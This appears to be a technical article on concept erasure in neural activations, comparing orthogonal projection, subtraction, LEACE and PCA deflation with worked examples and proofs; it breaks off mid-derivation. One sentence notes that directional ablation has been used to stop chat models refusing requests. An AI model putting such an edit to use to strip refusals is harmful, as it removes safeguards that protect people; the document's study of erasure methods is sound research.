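# Removing known directions from neural activations: projection versus subtraction

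## Directions in activation space and the two ways of removing them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. An *activation* is one such list, or vector, produced at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). In GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, each activation has 1,600 numbers. Many concepts, such as the gender of a noun or the sentiment of a review, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, meaning that activations with the concept tend to lie further along the direction than activations without it. Someone who knows the direction can try to remove the concept by editing the activations without changing the rest of the network. People do this to keep a hiring classifier from using gender, to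 find out whether a model relies on some piece of information, and to change how a language model behaves.

Most removals of a known direction from activations use one of two edits. *Orthogonal projection* deletes each activation's component along the direction. With *subtraction*, the person making the edit chooses how much of the direction to take away. The formulas look nearly alike, but their effects differ a good deal, and which edit works depends on who or what uses the activations afterwards.

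### Means, covariances and directions

A dataset of activations is a set of points, and its *mean* is their average, taken coordinate by coordinate. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their signed distances from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they are uncorrelated. The *covariance matrix* is the table of these variances and covariances. For example, the two points (3, 1) and (−1, 2) have mean (1, 1.5), variances 4 and 0.25, and covariance −1. The covariance is negative because the point further to the right is lower. *Whitening* rescales a dataset so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated.

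A *direction* d is a vector of length one. The dot product d·x multiplies the matching coordinates of d and x and adds up the results. Because d has length one, d·x is the signed length of x along d, called the component of x along d. Several directions span a *subspace*, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. For example, two non-parallel arrows on a tabletop span the plane of the tabletop.

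Researchers usually get the direction in one of two ways. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from activations. A linear probe computes w·x + b, with a weight vector w and a constant b, and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive, so w (scaled to length one) gives a direction. Or they can take the *mean difference*, the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it, which needs no training. The research group EleutherAI has published an argument for using the mean difference. It assumes only that the network contains some unobserved linear readout of the concept that beats a constant guess on the labelled data. The readout's weight vector must then have a positive dot product with the mean difference, so a step along the mean difference always moves the readout the intended way. No other direction has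 a better worst case for a step of the same length.

All this assumes that the concept has a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of that assumption, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The strong version is false because language models represent some features differently, such as by placing the days of the week on a circle. Even where the weak version holds, finding a direction can depend on how one specifies the concept. The survey describes an experiment on a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. Both descriptions carry the same information,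 but only the second matched a direction. A direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples can also pick up other features that happen to occur with the concept in those examples, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Projection and subtraction

*Fixed subtraction* replaces each activation x by x − ad, where the number a is the same for every activation. Papers on language models usually write this as an addition, x + αd, so that a negative α subtracts. *Orthogonal projection* replaces x by x − (d·x)d.

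In an example with d = (1, 0), the component along d is the first coordinate. The activation (3, 1) has the concept, and (−1, 2) does not.

| Edit | (3, 1) becomes | (−1, 2) becomes | Gap along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | 4 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Fixed subtraction of 2d | (1, 1) | (−3, 2) | 4 |
| Label-dependent subtraction | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 |

Projection gives the two points the same coordinate along d. Fixed subtraction moves both points left by the same distance, so the gap between them stays 4.

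Projection also subtracts a multiple of d, but the multiple depends on the input. It is 3 for the first point and −1 for the second, so projection adds d to the second point. Projecting again changes nothing because no component along d remains, while subtracting 2d again moves every point further. Adding 2d back undoes a fixed subtraction, but we can't undo a projection from its result alone, because (0, 1) might have come from (3, 1) or from (50, 1).

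Removing a whole subspace means subtracting the component along each of a set of orthogonal directions q₁, q₂ and so on that span it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) use both operations in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They add directions at set doses to make four language models more or less inclined to take risks, and they project directions out to find out what the effect depends on.

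The last row of the table shows a third method, *label-dependent subtraction*, which subtracts a vector that depends on each input's known concept label. Another EleutherAI post derives the version that changes the data least. When equally many inputs have and lack the concept, this version subtracts half the mean difference from the activations of inputs with the concept and adds half to the activations of the others. The table applies this along d only. The method needs each input's label at the time of the edit. A researcher with an annotated dataset has these labels, but a deployed system usually doesn't.

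With one point on each side, label-dependent subtraction looks much like projection, but the two give clearly different results once the points on each side vary. Suppose the activations with the concept have first coordinates 2 and 4, and those without it have −2 and 0. The averages are still 3 and −1. Projection sets all four numbers to zero. Label-dependent subtraction gives 0 and 2 in both groups, so the averages now agree, but the variation within each group remains.

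Projection also involves an implicit choice of zero point. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object that setting a component to zero treats the origin as the place where the concept is absent, although typical activations often lie far from the origin. They instead choose a reference point v₀ and remove the component of x − v₀ along d, so that every activation ends up with the same component along d as v₀. With the mean (1, 1.5) as the reference point, the two points of the example move to (1, 1) and (1, 2). Both methods remove the gap along d, but the reference point determines the value the points end up sharing. That value can greatly affect a later layer whose weights suit activations near the old mean.

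Orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point that has no component along d, but even this minimal change can affect other concepts. *PaCE* (2024) gives the example of an activation that means "red apple". If the directions for "red" and "apple" are not orthogonal, deleting "red" also removes part of "apple". An *oblique projection* also deletes the chosen direction but may adjust other coordinates to disturb the data less. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is an oblique projection.

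### Fixed readers and retrained adversaries

Whether an edit has "removed" a concept depends on whether the reader of the activations is retrained afterward. A *fixed reader* is a classifier or later network layer that is not retrained after the edit. A *retrained adversary* is someone who trains a new classifier on labeled, edited activations to recover the concept.

A fixed subtraction can defeat a fixed reader without hindering an adversary who can retrain. If the fixed reader outputs "yes" when the first coordinate is positive, it classifies both original points correctly. Subtracting 4d moves the points to (−1, 1) and (−5, 2), so the reader outputs "no" for both and the concept seems to be gone. But a retrained adversary only has to move the threshold from 0 to −3 to classify both points correctly again. However large a is, subtracting a·d lowers every linear score w·x + b by the same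 amount, a(w·d), which the adversary can cancel exactly by changing b.

Projection does better against the fixed reader, since the first coordinate is now 0 for both points and no threshold on it can separate them. But the projected points are (0, 1) and (0, 2), so an adversary who trains a new classifier can still separate them by the second coordinate. The concept survives because d = (1, 0) is not parallel to the mean difference of the two points, (4, −1). Projecting out (4, −1) instead sends both points to roughly (0.41, 1.65), where no classifier can tell them apart. In a larger dataset, the individual points would stay distinct and only the class averages would coincide. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal class averages are necessary and sufficient to stop every linear classifier.

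Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, met the same problem in real data. Their method trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects the data so that this classifier's output no longer depends on the input. They note that one round is not enough, because new classifiers can often still recover the concept from other directions. So they train another classifier on the projected data and project again, repeating until no new linear classifier beats guessing the majority class. The data are then *guarded* against linear classifiers. *Linear guardedness*, in the form used since, means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept from linearly guarded data, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses.

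Which kind of reader is right depends on the purpose. If the aim is to change what a frozen language model does, the reader is the model's own later layers, which do not adapt. If an organisation publishes edited data, anyone can train a new model on them, so success against one old classifier means very little.

### Where the methods come from

The idea that differences between vectors carry meaning goes back to word embeddings, which assign each word a vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues observed that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used such differences to remove gender from word vectors. They took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and kept the single direction g that accounted for most of the variation among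 the ten differences. They then split each word vector w into a gender part, (w·g)g, and the rest. For words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the gender part and rescaled the rest to length one. They credit Ben Schmidt with an independent and simpler proposal to project out one direction for each gender pair. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued that such edits mostly hid the bias, since the information remained in the vectors and a newly trained classifier could still recover it.

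Researchers then found a second use for erasure, as an experiment. According to the history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of information present in activations. But a model may not use all the information its activations contain. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property by repeated projection and measuring whether the model's word predictions suffer. They tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and left its prediction layer unchanged. With the input words visible, BERT predicted them with 94.1 percent accuracy. Removing coarse part-of-speech information, which took 264 directions, cut this to 61.9 percent, whereas removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7 percent. Probes could also detect where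 phrases begin, with 85 percent accuracy compared with 59 percent for guessing, yet removing that information did not harm the predictions.

Subtraction comes from a different line of research, on steering models. By 2016, researchers had shifted the internal vectors of image models along a "smile" direction, and in 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues used optimisation to find vectors that steer a language model's output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues did without the optimisation. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added a multiple of it while the model processed another text. They describe the added vectors as "virtual bias terms", constants like those a layer already contains. In GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer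 raised the share of outputs about weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), later work averaged the difference over many example pairs, which made the vectors more robust. By 2024, researchers were also applying projection to chat models as they ran, under the name *directional ablation*, most famously to stop them from refusing requests.

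Researchers working on erasure settled on projection because they were concerned with what classifiers could still recover, while those steering frozen models began with addition. The two lines of work have since grown closer, and *MidSteer* (2026) derives the standard steering recipe for erasure as a special case of the LEACE framework.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

We can prove how each operation changes the mean and covariance of a dataset, and which classifiers must then fail. These proofs are exact but assume that the distribution of the data is known. A direction estimated from a finite sample may be slightly wrong, and we need statistical analysis to determine how much of the concept remains after an edit along it.

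To test an edit against a retrained adversary, researchers save a model's activations, edit them and train new classifiers on the edited versions. If a classifier recovers the concept, the information was still there, but a failure shows only that the kinds of classifier they tried could not recover it with the amount of data they used.

Interventions in running models test a fixed reader, the model's later layers. If behaviour changes after an edit, those layers depended on something the edit altered, though not necessarily on the concept. Kocielnik and colleagues projected out directions for features such as quantities and response format while models answered questionnaires. The effect of steering collapsed, but it survived the removal of equally many random directions. This is weaker evidence of dependence than it appears, because the same projection also shifted the answers of unsteered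 models and so may simply have damaged their ability to produce an answer. A change in behaviour also doesn't show what a new classifier could still recover from the edited activations. This gap matters especially in training and in audits of released models, where the reader can change after the edit. The network's own weights adapt during training, and outsiders who hold a model's weights can retrain it as they like.

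## How each operation changes the covariance

A least-squares linear regression depends on the data only through means, variances and covariances. If an edit leaves the covariances unchanged, an adversary who fits a new regression to the edited activations predicts the concept as well as before.

In this example, the four activations (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −1) have mean (0, 0). The first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so the covariance matrix S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The direction to remove is d = (1, 0). The label z is 1 for (2, 1) and (0, 1), which have the concept, and 0 for the other two, which lack it.

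### Subtraction

Fixed subtraction turns an activation x into y = x − ad, and the mean m into m − ad. The deviation from the mean is still (x − ad) − (m − ad) = x − m. Variances and covariances are averages of products of these deviations, so S does not change. The covariance of each coordinate with the label does not change either, and is 0.5 for both coordinates in the example.

Because adding ad back undoes a fixed subtraction, the edit doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers either. If a function f predicts the concept from the original activations, then f(y + ad) predicts it from the edited activations y with the same accuracy. An adversary doesn't need to know a or d, because a network with trainable biases in its first layer can learn the shift. By contrast, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) treats erasure as inherently non-invertible and so allows only non-invertible maps,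 specifically orthogonal projections.

Label-dependent subtraction changes S because it moves the two classes by different vectors. The covariance matrix of a dataset with two classes is the sum of two parts: the average covariance within the classes, and p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the share of activations with the concept, δ is the mean difference, and δδᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢδⱼ. Label-dependent subtraction removes the second part and leaves the first unchanged. In the example, δ = (2, 2), so the second part is (1, 1; 1, 1). Subtracting (1, 1) from the activations with the concept gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and adding (1, 1) to the others gives the same two points. The covariance matrix is now (1, 0; 0, 0). EleutherAI derives this edit by predicting each activation from its label with least squares and keeping only the residual, plus a constant that preserves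 the mean.

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) study a one-sided version that changes the activations of only one class. They prove that the smallest such affine edit that makes the class means equal is a pure shift by the mean difference. The shift doesn't change that class's covariance, so if the two classes had different covariances before, they still do, and a nonlinear classifier may be able to use the difference. Singh and colleagues therefore derive another edit that also matches the covariances, which requires multiplying the activations by a matrix as well as shifting them.

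### Projection

Orthogonal projection multiplies each activation by P = I − ddᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The mean becomes Pm and the covariance matrix becomes PSP. To see what this does, rotate the coordinates so that d is the first axis. The covariance matrix then has the form

S = (v, cᵀ; c, R),

where v is the variance along d, c lists the covariances between the component along d and each other coordinate, and R is the covariance matrix of those other coordinates. In the example, v = 2, c = 1 and R = 1. Projection replaces v and c by zeros and leaves R as it was:

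PSP = (0, 0; 0, R).

In the example, the covariance after projection is (0, 0; 0, 1). The data no longer vary along d, so if the covariance matrix had full rank n before, its rank is now n − 1.

Projection multiplies the covariance with the label by P. Here the covariance changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The second coordinate still identifies the concept perfectly, since it is 1 for both activations with the concept and −1 for both without it. The covariance with the label is always a multiple of the mean difference, so projection brings it to zero only if d is parallel to the mean difference, as in the earlier example with two points.

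An adversary with some original activations can also learn from them how the coordinates relate, then use the unchanged R to estimate the component that the projection deleted. The best linear guess for the first coordinate is the value of the second. For the four activations, this gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, where the true values are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Every guess is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. The deleted coordinate has a variance of 2, so the surviving coordinate still predicts half of that variance.

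For any invertible S, the share of the deleted component's variance that a linear regression can predict from the remaining coordinates is

1 − 1 / ((dᵀSd)(dᵀS⁻¹d)).

In the example, dᵀSd is 2 and dᵀS⁻¹d is 1, so the predictable share of the deleted component's variance is again one half. With more dimensions, the share can be much larger. If ten other coordinates each contained a copy of the deleted component plus independent noise of the same variance, a regression on all ten would predict ten elevenths of the component's variance.

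### Matrix deflation in principal component analysis

Statisticians face the same problem in *principal component analysis* (PCA), which summarises data by the directions along which they vary most. The standard procedure finds the direction of greatest variance, removes its influence from the covariance matrix S (a step called *deflation*), and searches the modified matrix for the next direction. These directions are *eigenvectors* of S, meaning that multiplying one by S only rescales it. The scaling factor, the *eigenvalue*, is the variance of the data along that eigenvector.

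Sparse PCA restricts each direction to a few variables to make the result easier to interpret. The directions it finds are usually not eigenvectors. Mackey (2008), in *Deflation Methods for Sparse PCA*, pointed out that most researchers still used the old deflation step, which requires an eigenvector. Activation editing raises a similar problem, because a mean difference or a probe's weight vector need not be an eigenvector of the activations' covariance matrix.

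The old step is *Hotelling's deflation*. It subtracts the variance term vddᵀ from the covariance matrix:

S − vddᵀ = (0, cᵀ; c, R).

This subtracts from the covariance matrix, rather than subtracting a vector from each activation. In Mackey's example, which uses the same S and d as here, it gives (0, 1; 1, 1). No dataset can have this covariance matrix, because a coordinate with variance 0 is constant and must have covariance 0 with every other coordinate. The matrix's eigenvalues are 1.618 and −0.618, and the second would mean a negative variance along its eigenvector. Most sparse PCA methods assume a valid covariance matrix in every round, and Mackey notes that the leftover covariances may also cause the removed direction to reappear in later components.

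*Projection deflation* avoids this by editing the data before computing their covariance matrix. The edit is the orthogonal projection described above, and the resulting covariance matrix is (0, 0; 0, R).

*Schur complement deflation* also removes whatever the component along d predicts about the other coordinates. Its result is

(0, 0; 0, R − ccᵀ/v),

which is (0, 0; 0, 0.5) in the example. Mackey derives the formula by asking how much the variables would still vary if one already knew the component along d, assuming that the data follow a normal distribution. But the formula also describes an edit of the activations that needs no such assumption. Regress every coordinate on the component along d and keep the residuals. In the example, the regression predicts that the second coordinate is half the first. Subtracting the predictions turns (2, 1) and (−2, −1) into (0, 0), while (0, 1) and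 (0, −1) stay where they are.

| Operation | Covariance matrix | Total variance | Covariance of the edited second coordinate with the original first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1; 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed subtraction | (2, 1; 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Projection | (0, 0; 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Hotelling's deflation | (0, 1; 1, 1) | 1 | no edited data exist |
| Schur complement deflation | (0, 0; 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

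After Schur complement deflation, a linear regression cannot predict the deleted component from the remaining data, but the method removes more of the data than projection does. A nonlinear model may still predict the component. In the edited example, if the second coordinate is 0, the original first coordinate was 2 or −2; otherwise it was 0. This could not happen with normally distributed data, because uncorrelated variables in such data are independent.

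Removing d this thoroughly still doesn't remove the concept. After the Schur edit, activations with the concept have second coordinates 0 and 1, and those without it have 0 and −1. The class averages still differ because d = (1, 0) is the wrong direction for this concept. For a concept with two classes, *LEACE* applies the same form of edit to the direction that best predicts the label in a least-squares regression. In the example that direction is (0, 1), and removing it this way makes the two classes identical.

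### When the methods coincide

As long as the data vary along d, the three deflations agree if d is an eigenvector of S and disagree otherwise. In the rotated coordinates, Sd is the first column of S, which contains v followed by c. It is a multiple of d exactly when c = 0, so d is an eigenvector exactly when the component along d is uncorrelated with every other coordinate. In that case all three deflations give (0, 0; 0, R). If c is not zero, Hotelling's deflation leaves c in the matrix and the other two remove it. Schur complement deflation also lowers at least one variance in R, by cᵢ²/v, where cᵢ is the corresponding entry of c. Consistent with this, the predictable share is zero for an eigenvector and positive for any other direction.

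For whitened data, the covariance S is the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector. *MidSteer* assumes whitened data with a mean of zero when it derives the usual steering recipe for erasure using LEACE. Real activations rarely meet these assumptions unless someone whitens them first.

Using PCA to find the direction doesn't guarantee agreement either, because the direction must be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the data being edited. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed their gender direction as the leading component of ten differences between paired words, and that component need not be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary.

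### Removing several directions

Projecting out several directions one after another can restore variance along a direction that was already removed. Mackey gives an example with two coordinates and covariance S = (1, 0; 0, 1). Projecting out the diagonal direction, (0.707, 0.707), leaves (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5), which has zero variance along that direction. Projecting out (1, 0) next leaves (0, 0; 0, 0.5), and the variance along the diagonal direction rises to 0.25, a quarter of its original value.

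Projecting out the diagonal, (1, 1), leaves every activation on the line through the origin and (1, −1), where the two coordinates sum to zero. Projecting out (1, 0) next deletes the first coordinate, which moves (1, −1) to (0, −1). The coordinates no longer sum to zero, so the activation has a component along the diagonal again. Projecting out the diagonal a second time would bring back some of (1, 0). Alternating between the two projections halves the remaining variance each time but never removes all of it.

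The remedy is to remove the span of the directions in one step. One way is to replace each new direction by the part of it that is orthogonal to all earlier ones, rescaled to length one, and to project that out. This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. In the example it replaces (1, 0) by (0.707, −0.707). Another way is to put the directions into the columns of a matrix D and multiply each activation by

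I − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ,

a projection that Weylandt (2019), in *Multi-Rank Sparse and Functional PCA*, uses to deflate by several components at once. Both ways give the same result, provided that none of the directions is a combination of the others. In a space of only two dimensions they delete everything, since the two directions span the whole plane.

Schur complement deflation can't bring back variance along a direction it has already removed, because it moves activations only along directions in which they still vary. Mackey proves that orthogonalising the directions first doesn't change the result.

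Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their later projections do not undo the earlier ones. Each new classifier learns from data that have already lost the earlier directions, so its direction is orthogonal to them, and the product of all the projections is itself a projection. For a concept with two classes, n rounds remove at most n dimensions. Multiplying many projection matrices still accumulates rounding errors, so they recompute the joint projection from all the classifiers after each round.

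Directions that come from separate sources are not necessarily orthogonal. *CASteer* (2025), a method for removing concepts from image generators, computes a steering vector for each concept separately. For related concepts such as "hate" and "harassment", it averages the vectors. Averaging may work poorly for concepts with little in common, such as "Snoopy" and "nudity", so *CASteer* orthogonalizes their vectors with the Gram–Schmidt procedure before erasing the concepts.

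Order can matter even if no direction comes back. In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) remove attributes such as gender from multilingual models' text representations through a sequence of projections, some fitted to all the languages together and some to one language at a time. They point out that matrix products depend on the order of their factors, and they tried applying the shared projection before the language-specific ones and after them. Both orders reduced bias about equally well. This is limited evidence about order in general, because their algorithm computes each new direction from data that have already been projected. The directions are therefore orthogonal, and the order affects only which directions the algorithm finds. With directions fixed in advance, as in Mackey's example, the order could matter much more.

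### Experiments and a limit from 2026

Mackey compared the deflation methods on a standard test dataset for sparse PCA, which contains 13 measurements of 180 pit props (timbers that support a mine's roof). Each method extracted six components, each limited to four of the 13 variables. With a search algorithm called DCPCA, the six components explained 73.4 percent of the variance under Hotelling's deflation, 77.8 percent under projection and 79.3 percent under Schur complement deflation. Six unrestricted principal components explain 87 percent.

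With another search algorithm, GSLDA, Hotelling's deflation again came last of the three, but this time projection beat Schur complement deflation, 81.2 to 79.8 percent. On a larger dataset of gene expression in fruit fly embryos, the two were nearly tied at 76.8 and 77.0 percent, and Hotelling's deflation reached 75.1 percent. Orthogonalising the directions before projecting hardly changed the pit-props results (77.2 instead of 77.8 percent with DCPCA), so the return of previously removed directions did little harm there.

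In Weylandt's simulations, Schur complement deflation appears to have explained more variance than projection, especially when the true components were not orthogonal. He generated data from three known components plus noise and extracted three components with each method. When the true components were orthogonal, projection explained 35.6 percent of the variance, Schur complement deflation 37.1 percent, and Hotelling's deflation 26.8 percent. When they were not, the figures were 34.2, 46.5, and 16.2 percent.

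These experiments test sparse PCA, not neural activations, and their measure of success doesn't apply to erasure. A good deflation method for PCA prepares the data for finding the next component, so that the components together explain as much variance as possible. The goal of erasure is to leave little information about the concept in the data while preserving as much else as possible. Schur complement deflation can therefore be the best choice for the pit props data and still remove too much from a language model's activations. The algebra still applies, because it holds for any dataset with the given covariance matrix.

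*Spatial Kernel Restricted Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) uses projection deflation to find successive spatial patterns, and warns that errors in earlier directions alter the matrices used to estimate later ones. Liao, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Error-Propagation of Inexact Hotelling's Deflation for Principal Component Analysis*, analysed how such errors build up under Hotelling's deflation.

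Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* that a small error in the first round can destroy sparsity. They construct a covariance matrix whose two leading eigenvectors involve only two of the variables, then project out a direction that uses three variables and is arbitrarily close to the top eigenvector. The leading eigenvector of the remaining matrix involves every variable in the dataset, so a method that looks for a sparse leading eigenvector can no longer find one.

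The construction works because the top eigenvector has a very large variance. Suppose this variance is 100 and the squared cosine of the angle between the true and estimated directions is 0.99. The projection then leaves behind 1% of the variance, or 1, which equals the entire variance of the second eigenvector. The leftover also points almost entirely along the wrongly included third variable. Kumar and colleagues make that variable part of a weaker pattern spread over all the remaining variables, and the leftover combines with this pattern to form the new leading eigenvector. They leave open whether a modified form of deflation can avoid the problem. The arithmetic for the leftover variance also applies to activations. If the data vary enormously along the true direction, a slightly misaligned projection can leave behind as much variance as an ordinary direction has in total.

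## What must be removed to defeat every linear classifier

An edit can delete all the variance along a direction and still leave the concept easy to detect, as projecting out (1, 0) did in the last example. An edit stops linear classifiers trained in the usual ways from detecting a concept if and only if it makes the average activation the same in every class.

### Linear guardedness

As before, the label z is 1 for activations with the concept and 0 for the others, and a linear predictor gives each activation x the score w·x + b. A *loss function* measures how badly the score fits the label. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, converts the score into a probability that the concept is present, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. This loss is *convex* in the score, meaning that the loss at the average of several scores is never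 greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and the loss used to train support vector machines are also convex.

Activations *linearly guard* a label if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant score.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so guardedness does not limit it directly. Suppose three activations with the concept are −1, −1 and 2, and three without it are 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0. A classifier that answers "yes" for negative numbers is right four times out of six, but logistic regression would never find it, because its best weight here is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly notes that equal means do not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5, where AUROC is the probability that a random activation with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. But if a probe fully minimises a strictly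 convex loss on the data used to fit the edit, it outputs a constant, so its AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5. Guardedness therefore defeats linear classifiers trained by minimising a convex loss, but not necessarily a threshold chosen by maximising accuracy directly.

### Why equal means are necessary and sufficient

*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness, equal class means and zero covariance with the label are equivalent. For two classes, the proof takes three steps. As before, p is the share of activations with the concept, m is the overall mean and δ is the difference between the class means. Let m₁ be the mean of the activations with the concept.

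**Equal means imply guardedness.** If we replace each activation's score under any linear predictor with the average score in its class, the expected loss does not rise, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). Because the score is linear, the average score in a class is the score of the class mean. If both class means equal m, every activation now has the same score, w·m + b. So for each linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

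**Guardedness implies equal means.** One loss is enough to show this, and logistic loss is convenient. The best constant predictor assigns probability p to every activation. Now let w move slightly away from zero. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is the assigned probability minus the label, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to w is

E[(p − z)x] = pm − pm₁ = −p(1 − p)δ.

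If δ is not zero, moving w a small step along δ lowers the loss below that of the constant predictor. The label can therefore be guarded only if δ = 0.

**Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance.** The covariance of the activation with the label is

E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = pm₁ − pm = p(1 − p)δ,

which is zero exactly when δ is.

With more than two classes, each class gets its own 0-or-1 label and the same argument applies to each label, so every class mean must equal the overall mean. Another equivalent condition is that every linear predictor has the same average output in every class, which fairness researchers call *statistical parity*.

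These results concern averages over one dataset, so class means that are equal in the data used to fit an edit may still differ in new data or within subgroups of the same data.

### Which edits satisfy the condition

An affine edit replaces x by Mx + b, where M is a matrix and b a constant vector. The covariance of the edited activation with the label is M times the old covariance, or p(1 − p)Mδ. The edit therefore guards the label exactly when

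Mδ = 0.

The constant b has no effect. This condition accounts for both results from the last section. Fixed subtraction (M = I) leaves δ unchanged, and orthogonal projection (M = I − ddᵀ) removes it only if d is parallel to δ. With k classes, M must map every difference between class means to zero. These differences span at most k − 1 dimensions, so removing 17 dimensions is enough for 18 part-of-speech tags.

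Mean projection, which projects out the mean difference, already met this condition, and so did the full version of Spectral Attribute Removal. According to *LEACE*, the researchers who proposed them had not been able to prove that either method guards the label.

### One dataset under four edits

Consider two equally large classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The overall mean is zero and δ = (2, 0). Within each class the covariance matrix is (2, 1; 1, 1). Adding the part between the classes, p(1 − p)δδᵀ = (1, 0; 0, 0), gives the total covariance matrix

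S = (3, 1; 1, 1).

The weight vector of the best linear classifier is proportional to S⁻¹δ = (1, −1), so its score is x₁ − x₂. The second coordinate has mean 0 in both classes and carries no information about the concept on its own. But it rises and falls with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise. If each class is normally distributed, classifying by x₁ alone is right 76 percent of the time, and classifying by x₁ − x₂ is right 84 percent.

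Projecting out this classifier's direction does not fully remove the concept. The projection replaces both coordinates with their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the old classifier's score is always 0. But the mean difference becomes (1, 1), and a new classifier is right 67 percent of the time. Some of the difference remains because the class means differ along (1, 0), which is not the direction of the weight vector (1, −1) that best reads the concept.

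| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean difference left | Mean squared change | Rank of covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the classifier's direction | both coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Project out the mean difference | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Label-dependent subtraction | (x₁ − 1, x₂) with the concept, (x₁ + 1, x₂) without | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |

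The mean squared change is the average squared distance that the edit moves an activation. Projecting out the mean difference deletes x₁, whose variance is 3, so the mean squared change is 3. LEACE changes x₁ to x₂, and the average of (x₁ − x₂)² is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Label-dependent subtraction moves every activation by 1, so its mean squared change is 1, and it is the only one of the four edits that leaves two-dimensional variation.

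### Deriving LEACE

Many matrices satisfy Mδ = 0, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE is the affine edit that satisfies the condition with the smallest mean squared change. To derive it, we assume for now that the overall mean is zero and S is invertible.

Each coordinate of an edited activation is a linear combination of the original coordinates, u·x. It must be uncorrelated with the label, which means u·δ = 0. For each original coordinate xᵢ, the task is to find the closest u·x that meets this condition.

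The best classifier's score is s = (S⁻¹δ)·x, and its covariance with any linear combination u·x is uᵀSS⁻¹δ = u·δ. So a linear combination is uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. The problem is then to change xᵢ as little as possible so that it no longer correlates with s. Least-squares regression splits xᵢ into a multiple of s and a remainder uncorrelated with s. Any permitted replacement must lose the multiple of s, so the smallest change removes that multiple and keeps the remainder intact.

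The covariance of x with s is δ and the variance of s is δᵀS⁻¹δ, so subtracting the regression from every coordinate gives

r(x) = x − (s / δᵀS⁻¹δ) δ.

In the example, s is x₁ − x₂ and δᵀS⁻¹δ is 2, so LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂)(1, 0), which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). If the mean m is not zero, LEACE computes s from x − m instead, so the edit doesn't change the overall mean. If S is not invertible, a pseudoinverse replaces S⁻¹.

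The formula moves each activation along the mean difference δ and uses the classifier's direction S⁻¹δ to determine how far. Orthogonal projection uses δ to determine both the line an activation moves along and how far it moves.

Each coordinate is a separate regression problem, so weighting errors in some coordinates more than others does not change the best edit. *LEACE* proves that the same edit minimises the mean squared change for every measure of length that comes from an inner product. The derivation also works for numerical labels, such as a person's age, provided the adversary uses least-squares regression.

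### Whiten, project, unwhiten

*LEACE* gives an equivalent three-step form of the edit. First, whitening multiplies the centred activation by S⁻¹ᐟ², the inverse of the matrix square root of S. Next, an orthogonal projection removes the component along the whitened mean difference. Finally, multiplying by S¹ᐟ² undoes the whitening.

In the example, whitening turns the mean difference (2, 0) into about (1.31, −0.54). Take the activation (2, 1):

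1. Whitening gives (1.04, 0.65).
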